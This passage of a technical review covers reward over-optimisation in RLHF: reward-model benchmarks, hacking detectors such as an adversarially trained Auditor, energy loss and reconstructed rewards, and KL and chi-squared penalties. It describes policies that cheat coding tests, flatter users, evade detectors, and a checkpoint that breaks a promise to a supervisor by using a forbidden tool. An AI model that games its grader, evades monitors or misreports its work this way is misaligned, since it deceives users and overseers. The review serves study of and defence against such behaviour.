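where $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ is the largest value tested. If the two curves coincide, $\gamma$ is zero.

In Kim and colleagues' tests, $\gamma$ explained more than 70% of the variation in how well policies did after training with PPO. They call it the degree of over-optimisation, but it can be large before quality has peaked. Suppose the gold reward is $x(1-0.2x)$, as in the earlier example, and the proxy reward is $x$. At 1,024 responses, $\gamma$ is 0.48 while the gold reward is still just short of its peak. Measuring $\gamma$ also took more than 500,000 model runs for each reward model, so it is better suited to comparing reward models than to monitoring a training run.

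### Does a reward model's accuracy predict trouble?

Benchmark accuracy takes much less compute to measure, and developers can measure it before training starts. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, pairs a good response with a bad one and counts how often the reward model scores the good one higher. Kim and colleagues compared 16 ways of building such a test for maths. The table shows the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that four of them explained, with correctness as the gold reward and a 7-billion-parameter maths model as the policy.

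| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Variation in $\gamma$ explained |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 3% |
| Three style variants of one GPT-4o solution | Three style variants of one GPT-4o solution | 41% |
| One human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 89% |

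The first row is RewardBench's design for maths, which was almost useless here. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens because people skip steps, while solutions rewritten by GPT-4o averaged 407. A reward model can therefore pass the test by recognising how human solutions look, without checking the mathematics.

The better designs removed such shortcuts and drew on many models, but they may work less well in other settings. The benchmark and $\gamma$ used the same problems, and maths answers are unusually easy to check. One design explained about 90% of the variation in $\gamma$ but only 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained more than 83% of the variation in PPO results. In a test of safe behaviour with nine reward models, scores on RM-Bench, another public benchmark, had a strong negative correlation with best-of-16 results.

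Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied accuracy on general prompts. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on data with a different share of the labels flipped. Each model served as the gold standard with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much gold reward a policy gained by optimising the proxy, as a share of what it gained by optimising the gold model directly. They then compared this share with the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench.

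The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen, Lou and colleagues call the relationship weak. Accuracy can still help a developer reject a poor reward model, but reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. The 90 pairs also reuse the same ten models, which differ only in their label noise, so reward models from different developers might be harder to compare.

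Under the random-error model, accuracy would be all a developer needed. If $v$ is the share of the proxy's gain that is real, and responses and errors are normally distributed, the integral that Wen, Lou and colleagues solve numerically simplifies to

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{v}}{180^\circ}.$$

| Accuracy | Share of the proxy's gain that is real |
|---|---|
| 66.7% | 25% |
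| 75.0% | 50% |
| 83.3% | 75% |
| 89.8% | 90% |

This relationship predicts a smaller gain in quality, never a fall. In the experiments, some pairs of proxy and gold models followed this pattern, and gold reward barely fell. When a different model served as gold, gold reward clearly fell for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as the proxies in those pairs.

Giving each prompt more than two responses helped only slightly. With five, the correlation for PPO rose from 0.64 to 0.67. Testing the reward model on responses from the policy's starting model did not consistently improve the prediction.

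### A detector trained against an opponent

A reward model outputs a single score for each response, but its activations just before that score contain more information and may reveal an exploit even when the score looks normal. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a small network, the Auditor, to estimate from these activations the probability that a response is genuine. They train it against the Hacker, a policy that receives the proxy reward plus a bonus for escaping detection. They alternate between training the two and keep the reward model fixed.

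The Auditor learns from responses that people preferred, as examples of genuine quality, and from the Hacker's output, as examples of exploits. But some of the Hacker's responses may simply be good. To filter them out, the method computes

$$S = (1-C)\,G.$$

$G$ is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred response, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. $C$ measures how closely the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's matches the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one in activation space, and is 1 when the two directions are the same. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, so $G$ is 2. If $C$ is 0.9, $S$ is only 0.2 and the Hacker's response may well be genuine, but if $C$ is 0.2, $S$ is 1.6 and the response is a likely exploit.

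The researchers tested the Auditor on sycophancy, excessive length and code that cheats its tests. In one comparison they used 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high proxy rewards:

| Detector | Mean score, genuine | Mean score, exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The Auditor separated the groups better than GPT-4 did, but the genuine responses came from the same pool as the Auditor's training examples, which may have helped it.

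The Auditor's average AUC across the three kinds of exploit was 0.82. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen genuine response above a randomly chosen exploit, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also reports that, on Llama-3.1-8B, the Auditor wrongly flagged 4.4% to 6.8% of genuine responses and missed 5.2% to 8.6% of exploits. Error rates that low imply an AUC of at least 0.85 for every kind of exploit, so the 0.82 average can't come from the same test. The AUC is the safer guide to how the method might do elsewhere.

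To check whether the Auditor had learned only the direction used in $C$, Beigi and colleagues built a test in which genuine responses had low alignment with that direction and exploits had high alignment. The Auditor's AUC fell only to 0.79, while the AUC of a detector that used only the direction fell from 0.64 to 0.43, worse than chance.

Auditors had more trouble with exploits they hadn't been trained on. Those trained on either sycophancy or length detected the other with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 when they were trained or tested on cheating on code. Yet training a Hacker only to cheat on code also raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. A developer who trains an Auditor on one exploit may therefore miss another that appears alongside it.

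### Outliers and energy loss

Another way to detect over-optimisation is to look for responses that are very different from anything the reference model writes. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers before scoring it. Training rewards the model for keeping information that predicts people's choices and penalises it for keeping other information about the text. Responses that GPT-4 judged to be over-optimised tended to have numbers far from those of the reference model's responses.

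To measure this, the method groups the policy's responses into clusters, finds the centre of each, and measures the distance $d_i$ from that centre to the nearest response by the reference model. If cluster $i$ contains $|C_i|$ responses, the Cluster Separation Index is

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\,d_i.$$

If 90 responses form a cluster at distance 0.5 and 10 form another at distance 8, the first cluster adds 45 to the index and the second adds 80, so a small group of strange responses can dominate it. The index also grows with the number of responses, so comparing checkpoints requires samples of equal size.

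In a run with an ordinary reward model on prompts asking for help, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high as outliers appeared. Developers can use the index to monitor training against any reward model, but they also have to train an InfoRM model, because outliers in ordinary reward models' activations were only weakly related to over-optimisation. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the index detects over-optimisation with some delay and requires generating responses to a test set.

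Another measure, energy loss, comes from the policy's final layer, so it needs no second reward model. The "energy" of a set of activations is the sum of their absolute values. If the final layer receives the activations 3, −1 and 2 and outputs 1, −1 and 1, the energy falls from 6 to 3, a loss of 3. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages this loss over the tokens in a response.

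In experiments on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, energy loss rose during training on both dialogue and summarisation. It rose more in responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking than in normal ones. GPT-4's labels agreed with people's more than 95% of the time, but its instructions described the faults to look for, such as excessive caution and repetition. Energy loss also rose in normal responses, so a developer would have to find a suitable cutoff for each model.

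The paper offers a theoretical explanation, a bound on the mutual information between prompt $X$ and response $Y$, which measures how much the response depends on the prompt:

$$I(X;Y) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E(X)+\alpha)^2\big] + \log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\Delta E$ is the energy loss and $\sigma$ is a positive constant. The paper defines $\alpha$ as the average output energy minus the average input energy, which is the negative of the average energy loss. The expectation is therefore the variance of energy loss across prompts. If every prompt's energy loss rises by the same amount, the bound doesn't change, so it can't explain why a higher average energy loss should make responses less relevant.

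The experiments are better evidence. Miao and colleagues measured a response's relevance by comparing its perplexity with and without the prompt. If the prompt makes a response no easier to predict, the response probably has little to do with it. Responses with excessive energy loss scored lower on this measure, so comparing the two perplexities may help detect generic padding that ordinary perplexity does not reveal.

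### Reconstructing the reward a policy follows

A developer can also reconstruct a reward from a trained policy's behaviour. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula as DPO, in which a response's reward depends on how much more probable training has made it. The method needs only samples from the models before and after RLHF. For each prompt, it mixes one response from the trained policy with four from the earlier model and trains a network to pick out the trained policy's response. The scores this network learns are the reconstructed reward.

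A second network, a sparse autoencoder, splits the reconstructed reward into many features, only a few of which are active in any one response. The reward then becomes a sum:

$$\hat R(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c.$$

Here $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, $\omega_i$ is its effect on the reward, and $c$ is a constant. The method uses 100 to 500 examples of known hacking. It marks a feature as suspect if the feature adds to the reward on those examples, and by at least two standard deviations more than usual. In a policy biased towards length, it found 22 suspect features, including eight for wordy elaboration, six for restatement and five for needless caveats.

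The reconstruction worked well in controlled tests. Its rankings had correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with those of five known reward models. The suspect features then detected hacked responses with these AUCs:

| Kind of hacking | Proxy reward | Simple rule for that fault | Suspect features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation with a synthetic gold reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
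| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The abstract describes detection with more than 90% precision, but precision is a different measure from AUC, and these AUCs are the more detailed evidence. The method also depends on knowing in advance what hacking looks like. The reconstructed reward includes any change in the policy's style, even a harmless one such as a new choice of synonyms, so known examples are needed to identify which changes matter.

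Beigi and colleagues designed the method for use after training and describe continuous monitoring as an open problem. A developer could apply it to saved checkpoints, but each would need its own reconstruction, and the best results took about 50,000 pairs of responses.

### What is the policy trying to please?

Two policies can give the same good answers, one because it follows what users want and the other because it follows what its grader rewards. Their answers differ only when users' wishes and the grader's rewards conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) creates such conflicts by changing what a model believes.

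In one experiment, researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents describe a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents never show a model acting on either preference. If, for example, a copy uses a style 80% of the time when the grader prefers it, and the other copy uses it only 30% of the time when users prefer it, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

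Telling the model about the grader in a prompt would be simpler, but models may recognise this as a test and behave accordingly. Opposing preferences also matter because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that the others agreed, so the researchers couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please.

The team applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies, covering three harmless style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader on average. The results changed comparatively little across checkpoints when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

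A further experiment set finishing a task against honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

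Højmark and colleagues measure such gaps in log-odds for the style tests, because percentages can't move far once they are near 0 or 100. On that scale, the gap here grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint had broken its promise nearly as often before it read any of the documents, so its large increase in honesty once it believed honesty earned reward is the striking result.

The method did well on models with known aims, though not perfectly. It was tested on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please one of the grader, OpenAI's leadership or users. It correctly identified the first two on every coding test. On three of four tests, its results wrongly suggested that the third slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way. The method also identified a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat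 on coding tasks. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for that version and 33 for the original.

The o3 result comes from one training run in which the grader scored code automatically, so it is only indirect evidence about reward models trained on people's preferences. The test also can't locate the peak in quality, because a policy may start following its grader while its answers are still improving, and another may exploit a reward model without representing a grader at all. But it could warn a developer that good behaviour depends on what the policy predicts will earn reward. Finding no gap is less informative, because the model may have failed to recall the documents.

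### What happens when training uses the detector?

Once a developer has a detector, an obvious step is to penalise whatever it flags. Miao and colleagues did this with energy loss, using the reward

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \eta\,\big|\Delta E_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)-\Delta E_{\pi}(x)\big|.$$

The weight $\eta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised when its energy loss moves away from the reference model's. On a general set of instructions, GPT-4 preferred the Llama 3 policy trained with this penalty in 51% of comparisons, and preferred one trained with a KL penalty in 20%. The policy trained with the energy-loss penalty also produced far fewer responses that GPT-4 identified as hacking, and fewer outliers in InfoRM's space. The reward included neither of those checks, so the improvement was probably real.

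Beigi and colleagues also used the Auditor in the reward, multiplying the proxy reward by a power of the Auditor's estimate of how likely the response was to be genuine. This reduces the reward for suspected exploits, provided that rewards are positive, since shrinking a negative reward towards zero would raise it. On Llama-3.1-8B, cheating on code fell from 56.9% with ordinary PPO to 18.4% with this penalty, and the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose slightly, from 37.1% to 38.4%. Stronger penalties reduced cheating further but began to suppress genuine answers.

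Once the policy is penalised for what a detector flags, the detector is no longer an independent check. Suppose one exploit adds 2 points to the reward and another adds 1.5, and the detector detects only the first. With a 3-point penalty, the first exploit loses the policy 1 point overall, so the policy moves to the second. The detector stops flagging responses, but they may be just as bad. Similarly, when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, their policy became overconfident instead of long-winded. A penalty for mentioning shortcuts may also teach a model to stop mentioning them without taking any fewer.

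Training the Auditor against an opponent makes evasion harder, but only for the kinds of exploit that the opponent finds. A developer who penalises one detector's signal in the reward can reserve a second detector for evaluation. Using the second detector to choose a checkpoint still favours checkpoints that evade it, but far more weakly than training against it would. By the best-of-n formula, picking the best of ten checkpoints amounts to at most 1.4 nats of selection, whereas a penalty in the reward acts on every update.

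## How well do KL penalties and early stopping limit it?

A KL penalty lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from the reference model, whether the move improves the text or damages it, so it requires no detector or list of known exploits. Early stopping is simpler, because the developer ends training before the policy has moved too far. Either can prevent a collapse, but the developer still has to find out how far the policy can move before quality falls, and a penalised run may reach no higher quality than an unpenalised run that stops at the right moment.

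### What the penalty does to an exploit

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see in the formula given earlier for the policy that exactly maximises the standard objective. With its constant written out, it is

$$\pi^{\star}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the first equation for $r$ and substituting it into the standard objective gives

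$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\star}).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^\star$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^\star$ is the best policy.

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with a sound answer 99% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time, and the proxy reward is 1 for the sound answer and 6 for the exploit. The odds of the exploit under the trained policy are $(0.01/0.99)\,e^{5/\beta}$, so it makes up 60% of the policy's answers when $\beta$ is 1, 11% when $\beta$ is 2 and 3% when $\beta$ is 5. The penalty never pushes the exploit's share below the original 1%, because the reward model still scores it higher than the sound answer.

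A large $\beta$ also limits improvements. For example, the reference model might give an ordinary answer 89% of the time, a better one 10% of the time, and one that exploits the proxy 1% of the time. These answers have proxy rewards of 1, 3 and 6, and gold rewards of 1, 3 and 0.

| $\beta$ | Ordinary answer | Better answer | Exploit | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 89% | 10% | 1% | 1.19 |
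| 5 | 83% | 14% | 3% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 69% | 21% | 9% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 29% | 24% | 48% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 97% | 0.08 |

Quality rises and then falls as the penalty weakens, just as it does during training. The best setting, near 2, depends on how much the reward model overrates the exploit, which the developer doesn't know.

Korbak interprets the same formula as Bayesian inference, an argument first published with Perez and Buckley in 2022. The reference model is the prior, the reward is evidence about what people prefer, and the best policy is the posterior. In the first example, the prior odds are 99 to 1 against the exploit, and the evidence from the reward model favours the exploit by $e^{5/\beta}$ to 1. Under this interpretation, $\beta$ expresses how much the developer trusts the reward model, and the same trust applies to every score, including scores for kinds of text that labellers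 never saw.

### Early evidence for the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue passages from novels, using a sentiment classifier as the reward and no KL penalty. The policy continued different passages with the same string of words, including "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this text 99.97% likely to be positive.

In another experiment, entropy was rewarded without penalising distance from the reference model. The output became more varied but was still gibberish, because an entropy bonus, unlike the KL penalty, does not reward fluency.

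The penalty let the team measure how much reward the policy gained per nat of divergence from the reference model. They estimated the ideal policy by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$, then compared it with policies trained by PPO. As divergence increased, reward rose and the text became less natural. After 2 million training samples, the trained policies still had much lower reward than the ideal policy at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. The formula therefore describes the policy that training approaches, and a real run may stop before reaching it.

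Runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the team therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ during training:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

The clip function keeps the error $e_t$ between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 10 nats and the policy's divergence is 11, $\beta$ rises by 1%. At 20 nats it rises by 2%, the most the rule allows in one step. At that rate, $\beta$ doubles in about 35 steps. The targets were 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. This controller makes the divergence predictable, but someone still has to choose the target.

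An accident in the same project shows that a KL penalty can keep text fluent without preventing objectionable content. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, but it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy's text stayed fluent and close to natural language throughout. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy learned to write nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The team was asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

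### A penalty or an early stop?

Gao and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty improves the trade-off between quality and divergence or only limits how far the policy moves. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several penalty weights, and plotted gold reward against KL divergence. The runs followed the same curve. A heavier penalty made a run settle at an earlier point on the curve, which stopping an unpenalised run early would also have reached.

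The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence. This fits the formula, since $\pi^\star$ has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same distance from the reference model. But the gold reward did not measurably improve, so the gap between the two rewards widened. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. It also comes from one policy size and a synthetic gold reward. Their runs without a KL penalty were still partly restrained, because PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's drift from the reference model. They don't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

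If the result holds generally, the penalty is mainly a convenience. With a suitable $\beta$, a run settles near a good policy, so the developer needn't stop it at exactly the right step. If $\beta$ is too small, the run still passes the peak, but more slowly than an unpenalised run.

### When a small divergence hides a large error

Even a strict KL limit can fail if the reward model makes rare but very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

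The proof constructs a policy that behaves like the reference model nearly all the time. With a small probability $\alpha$, it instead gives a response whose score exceeds $t$. Choosing $\alpha=c/t$ raises the average score by about $c$ or more, however large $t$ is. If the reference model gives such responses with probability $q$, the divergence is roughly

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q}.$$

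As $t$ grows, $\alpha$ shrinks and $\log(1/q)$ grows. With a heavy tail, $\alpha$ shrinks faster than $\log(1/q)$ grows, so the KL divergence approaches zero. The table gives the KL divergence needed to raise the average score by at least 10 for three kinds of tail.

| Chance that the reference model's score exceeds $t$ | Cost at $t$ = 1,000 (nats) | Cost at $t$ = 1,000,000 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
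| $1/t^3$ (heavy) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light) | 9.9 | 10 |
| Normal distribution (light) | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy can gain an average score of 10 with almost no KL divergence by giving one hugely overrated response in every 100,000. Its real quality stays where it started, because the other 99,999 responses are still the reference model's. This doesn't work when the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are also independent and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises expected quality without bound.

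The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together. They are more worried about runs with a fixed KL target, such as those that use Ziegler and colleagues' controller. Once the average score is large, a policy at its KL limit may gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers, even if it has to give up some quality elsewhere to stay within the limit.

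Two open reward models, one with about 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with about 7 billion, were tested for heavy-tailed scores. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed.

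Sampling rarely produces the responses with the most extreme rewards, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but Llama would almost never write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13 nats and raise average reward by only about 0.02.

This is fair evidence that those two reward models don't have heavy-tailed errors. It is weaker evidence about other models, and the tests measured scores, so the tail of the errors can only be inferred. Kwa and colleagues add that errors and quality are probably not independent in practice, so light tails alone don't guarantee that a KL penalty will work. A developer can rule out the extreme case by capping the reward, since a bounded score can't have a heavy tail.

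### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

The KL divergence charges for the logarithm of how much more probable a response has become. If a policy makes an exploit 1,000 times as likely, the log ratio is only 6.9. A chi-squared penalty charges for the ratio itself, through

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which is 1 when the policy equals the reference model. The chi-squared divergence is $C-1$, up to a constant factor.

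Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this is the right quantity because it limits how much the reward model's accuracy can deteriorate. Let $\delta$ be the reward model's error on a response. In simplified form,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\delta|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|\delta|\right]\le\sqrt{C(\pi)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\delta^2]}.$$

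The last factor is the typical error on the reference model's own responses, which a developer can estimate from held-out comparisons. If that error is 0.1, a policy with $C=4$ has an average error of at most 0.2. A small KL divergence gives no such bound. In the heavy-tailed example, the divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats while $C$ rises from 100,000 to 100 million.

Huang and colleagues add the chi-squared penalty to DPO by replacing $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in its loss with $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and clipping extreme values. They keep the logarithm because DPO's derivation fails if any probability can reach zero. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the best policy under this combined penalty can make a response at most about $1+R/\beta$ times as likely as it was under the reference model, compared with about $e^{R/\beta}$ times under KL alone.

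In the example with three answers, a KL penalty gives an average gold reward of at most about 1.33, whatever the value of $\beta$. The combined penalty with $\beta$ at 0.15 gives an average of 2.2, with the policy choosing the better answer 73% of the time and the exploit 26%. The example suits the combined penalty because the exploit starts out ten times rarer than the better answer. If the exploit had been the more common of the two, penalising rare answers would have favoured it.

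The method was tested on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the Reddit summary comparisons, and GPT-4o judged the win rates. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | DPO | With chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
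| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The chi-squared penalty made a bad choice of settings far less harmful. It did not clearly raise the best result, since the two figures in the first row have overlapping margins of error. Over-optimisation still occurred, as the win rate at the larger $\beta$ fell from 56.5% to 48.0% with more training. The penalty also kept the policy much closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same $\beta$, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty overall.

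*Correlated Proxies* reaches a similar penalty from a different starting point. It assumes only that proxy and gold reward have a positive correlation $\rho$ across the reference model's responses. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference model, and call them $P$ and $G$. The part of the proxy unrelated to quality, $P-\rho G$, has a variance of $1-\rho^2$. Applying the same inequality to this part gives

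$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G]\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=C(\pi)-1.$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, a proxy gain of 1.5 standard deviations guarantees a gold gain of nearly 0.4, but a proxy gain of 1 does not guarantee any gold gain. The bound also implies how strong the penalty should be, and that strength increases as the correlation weakens. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

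The RLHF experiment in *Correlated Proxies* used a larger reward model as gold and five runs per setting, and reports the median for the best penalty weight:

| Training | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

Training with either penalty did far better than training without one. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because the comparison did not include early stopping. Chi-squared scored 0.13 higher than KL, which is less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, though the chi-squared runs varied much less. The researchers also found that a policy trained on their "true" reward for long enough could exploit it, so even the gold scores in the table are only approximate.

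### Aiming for a score instead of a distance

A developer who knows the proxy score at which quality peaks can make that score the training target. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) developed this idea for systems that combine several reward models, each measuring a different aspect of quality. Each reward model has a point beyond which a higher score no longer indicates better text, and correlations between the reward models shift these points.

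Their method gives each reward model a weight that changes during training. In the simplest version, with one reward model and a threshold $\theta$, the policy minimises its divergence from the reference model while reaching the threshold:

$$\min_\pi\max_{\mu\ge0}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mu\big(\theta-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\big).$$

The weight $\mu$, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the average score is below $\theta$ and falls when it exceeds $\theta$. Dividing the objective by $\mu$ gives the standard objective with $\beta=1/\mu$. Constrained training therefore resembles Ziegler and colleagues' controller, which also adjusts $\beta$ but targets a divergence instead of a score.

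Moskovitz and colleagues report that keeping each reward model within its useful range improved evaluation results. They also describe a way to search for the thresholds within a single run, which avoids training many policies but still requires measuring real quality during the run. *L3Ms* (2024) found that learned multipliers of this kind were extremely sensitive to the learning rate. Its method replaces them with a penalty that grows steeply as a score approaches its limit. In its tests, models trained this way met the helpfulness and harmlessness requirements and predicted the task data better than models trained with learned multipliers.

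### Mixing in pretraining text

The InstructGPT project added a different safeguard. Alongside the reward and the KL penalty, it trained the policy to keep predicting ordinary text from pretraining, by adding

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

to the objective, where $\gamma$ sets the weight of this term. The problem was that RLHF had made the models worse at some public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation.

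Mixing in pretraining text greatly reduced these losses without making labellers like the responses less. Raising the KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on two reading-comprehension tests.

This is good evidence that the mix protects abilities the reward model doesn't measure, but not that it prevents exploits. A policy can predict web pages well and still flatter users in its answers, because the added term applies only to the web pages. The term also directly lowers the policy's perplexity on human writing, so that perplexity is no longer an independent check.

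### Choosing where to stop

Each of these methods requires the developer to choose a number, such as a penalty weight, a target divergence, a threshold or a stopping step. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* finds the threshold for its version of constrained training by training policies without a KL penalty and plotting the proxy score against a gold model's score to see where the gold score starts to fall. It repeats this several times and keeps the most cautious threshold.

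Human raters can replace the gold model, but each point on the plot is then expensive. A developer can save money by using a held-out reward model to narrow the range, then paying for human comparisons at only a few checkpoints within it. Fitting the curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, $d(a-b\log d)$, might in principle save even more, because two measurements are enough to determine $a$ and $b$.

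Suppose a policy beats the reference model in 64% of comparisons at 9 nats and 67% at 36 nats. Converting the win rates to Bradley–Terry scores and solving for the constants puts the peak at about 45 nats. But with 500 comparisons per checkpoint, the 67% figure has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If it had been 65%, the estimated peak would be 24 nats, and at 69% it would be 115.

The win-rate curve is flat near its peak, and stopping too early lowers the win rate less than stopping too late. If the peak is at 45 nats, with a win rate of 67.1%, stopping at 24 gives 66.5% and stopping at 115 gives 64.6%. This favours stopping early, especially since labellers may miss some of the damage that comes later. Retraining the reward model may move the peak, so the developer has to measure it again.

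### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Training against a learned reward model still usually includes a KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) calls the penalty pivotal to current methods for limiting reward hacking, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) treats it as part of the standard procedure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also includes it, but advises developers to check the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests, regardless of the reward model's score.

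Some newer methods vary the penalty within a run. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts $\beta$ separately for each pair of responses in DPO. The method estimates how the policy would behave with a slightly larger or smaller $\beta$ by combining the outputs of the current policy and the reference model, which DPO computes anyway. It relaxes the penalty for a pair if a smaller $\beta$ would separate the chosen response from the rejected one more clearly, and tightens it if a larger $\beta$ would. The method beat ordinary DPO and most of its variants on three chatbot benchmarks. Model judges score those benchmarks, so the gains may partly reflect the judges' preferences.

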